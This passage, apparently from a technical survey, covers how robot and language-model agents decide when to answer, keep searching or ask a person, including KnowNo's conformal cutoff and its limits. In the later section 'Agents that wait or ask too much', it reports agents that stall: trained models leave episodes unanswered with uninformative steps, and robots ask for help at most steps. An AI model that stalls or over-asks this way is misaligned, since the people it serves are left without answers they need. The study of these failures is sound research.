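Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, gave a policy the history of its actions and observations, and trained its network to reconstruct the exact belief as a side task. Designers can remove the part of the network that outputs the belief before using the robot. In one task, a robot finger had to push the right-hand of two bumps without disturbing the other, so it first had to find out by touch which bump was which.

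It was the only learned method tested that succeeded every time on all three simulated touch tasks, and the policies then worked on a real robot without further training. An agent that received the exact belief as input did worse on these tasks, so the side task probably helped by making learning easier. The side task may have helped more here than in RLVB because the network had to learn what to remember, whereas RLVB's agents could reread their whole history of actions and observations.

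### Set a threshold from the costs of error and delay

Designers can also add a simple rule at run time, such as showing the agent its first answer and asking it to check whether it has enough evidence. Sin and colleagues found that this raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed it by less than 2 points on the other benchmarks. On the tasks with cups, lamps and blocks, the models usually repeated their first answer.

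A confidence threshold takes the stakes into account. Suppose a wrong answer costs $L$, each further step costs $k$, and a step settles the question with probability $q$ and otherwise reveals nothing. Gathering evidence until the question is settled takes $1/q$ steps on average and so costs $k/q$. If the agent's best answer is right with probability $p$, answering now has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$. The agent should answer when

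$$p > 1 - \frac{k}{qL}$$

If an error carries a penalty of 50 and each step a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold for acting is 0.98 when the next step is certain to settle the question. The threshold falls to 0.60 when one step in twenty settles it. When only one step in fifty does, the threshold is zero, and the agent should give its best guess at once. A fixed threshold of 0.98 would make the agent search for far too long in the last two cases.

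This rule needs a calibrated $p$. Post-trained language models are often overconfident, so they would stop too soon.

### Ask when several options remain

Conformal prediction, which LUCID used to set its error limit, can set a threshold even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that follow instructions in plain language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

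1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

To find the cutoff, the researchers label the correct option in 400 example scenarios and record the probability that the model gave it. For a target of 85 percent, they sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 341st. If that value is 0.2, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. When the two bowls have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, it keeps both and asks for help, but when they have 0.85 and 0.12, it keeps only the first and acts. In practice, the researchers set the cutoff slightly lower, so the robot keeps more options.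 This makes them 99 percent confident that a cutoff based on these 400 examples will meet the target.

In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect what it sees later, so the steps are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, using the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in each task.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this statistical rule for requesting help with an uncalibrated confidence threshold. It also describes later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty. A person's answer can settle which bowl the robot should use, but it won't help if the robot cannot grasp that bowl.

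### What the conformal guarantee covers

The options kept are guaranteed to include the correct one in at least 85 percent of new scenarios. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot's plan will be right at least that often. The guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are, because worse probabilities lead to more questions. In a kitchen test, the robot asked in 67 percent of trials with Google's PaLM 2. When the researchers repeated the planning with GPT-3.5, it asked in 86 percent.

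The 85 percent is an average over all scenarios, including those in which a person helps, so it does not mean that the robot is right 85 percent of the time when it acts alone. In the kitchen test, 13 percent of the robot's plans were wrong, and it did not ask for help in 33 percent of trials. If all the wrong plans had been in those trials, it would have been wrong in 39 percent of the trials in which it acted alone.

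The guarantee also treats all errors as equally serious. If the model gave the metal bowl a probability of 0.85 and the plastic one 0.12, the robot would put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. That error would count the same as fetching the wrong drink.

Ren and colleagues assume that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, 87 percent of plans were correct but only 76 percent of tasks succeeded, below the 85 percent target. They also assume that people answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses that assumption with a method that chooses informative questions that are easy to answer.

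Finally, the guarantees require new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that they "collapse" when the distribution changes. For motion planning, Rahaman proposes observing a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density, and generating synthetic calibration data for its current value. The method then adds a margin for errors in the synthetic data. It can handle only changes that the chosen quantity captures.

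*INSIGHT* (2025) compares two ways of deciding when a robot needs help, a trained predictor and conformal rules, on familiar scenes and on scenes with moved or unfamiliar objects. The conformal guarantee formally holds only for the familiar scenes. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training on deliberately altered scenes makes a robot's failure detector more reliable when conditions change.

### Agents that wait or ask too much

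An agent could avoid rash answers by never answering. After RLVB training, the models left 19 percent of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, up from 7 percent before training. Almost all of the unanswered episodes were Minesweeper games, in which the trained models kept taking steps that revealed little or nothing.

The reward helps explain this. In the cups example, a premature guess scores −7.42, but in most tasks a useless step scores only about 0.2 below the best one. When the agent often misreads its evidence, the teacher also lowers the value of answering, which can encourage even more waiting.

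Sin and colleagues tried three training changes with Qwen3.5-4B. They had the teacher treat the agent's reading of its evidence as correct, rejected steps that could reveal nothing, and used the teacher's own action as an example when the agent had found no acceptable one. The share of unanswered episodes fell from 19 to 15 percent on the HiddenGames tasks that require an answer, and from 12 to 6 percent on Pro-Worlds. Accuracy improved clearly only on RoboQuest, by 2.9 points.

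A robot can likewise ask too often. In a food-sorting task, KnowNo completed 74 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent for a robot that never asked, but it asked for help at least once in 92 percent of trials. A simpler rule added up the model's uncalibrated probabilities until they reached the 75 percent target. It asked for help at 87 percent of steps, compared with 58 percent for KnowNo.

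*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that poor confidence scores also make conformal sets too large, so the robot asks for help too often. Its method first infers what the person might want and then judges how well each behaviour fits. The paper reports that this improved calibration and reduced requests for help.

### Measure both errors together

Sin and colleagues sorted episodes by how they ended, because accuracy alone does not separate supported answers from lucky ones, or wrong answers from unfinished searches. The table shows the percentage of episodes with each outcome for Qwen3-VL-4B on all three benchmarks combined.

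| How the episode ended | Untrained, with belief line | RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with sufficient evidence | 10.1 | 36.1 |
| Right, but too early | 13.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong and too early | 72.2 | 32.4 |
| Wrong, despite sufficient evidence | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| No answer | 1.9 | 9.4 |

They also counted how often the agent answered when it had insufficient evidence and when it had sufficient evidence. A perfect agent would never answer in the first case and always answer in the second. On the tasks with cups, lamps and blocks, training Qwen3-VL-4B with a belief line reduced how often it answered with insufficient evidence from 80 to 4 percent of turns. But it also answered less often with sufficient evidence, down from 95 to 53 percent, so the trained agent failed to answer on almost half of the turns when it should have.

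Whether the added accuracy justifies the added steps depends on how much saving a step is worth. On RoboQuest, training this model raised its accuracy by 27.2 points over the untrained version with a belief line, and it took 5.8 more steps per episode. If wrong and missing answers are equally bad, the training is worthwhile as long as saving a step is worth less than 4.7 percent of the value of a right answer. On Pro-Worlds, accuracy rose by 10.5 points and the model took 21.9 more steps, so the limit is about 0.5 percent.

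The same calculation works for asking a person for help. In the kitchen test, KnowNo's success rate was 25 percentage points higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it made an average of 0.67 requests per task. Asking was therefore worthwhile on average if the burden of one request was less than about 37 percent of the value of a completed task. Ren and colleagues also plotted success against the rate of requests for a range of targets in simulation. A designer can use such a curve to find the point beyond which the extra successes no longer justify more requests.
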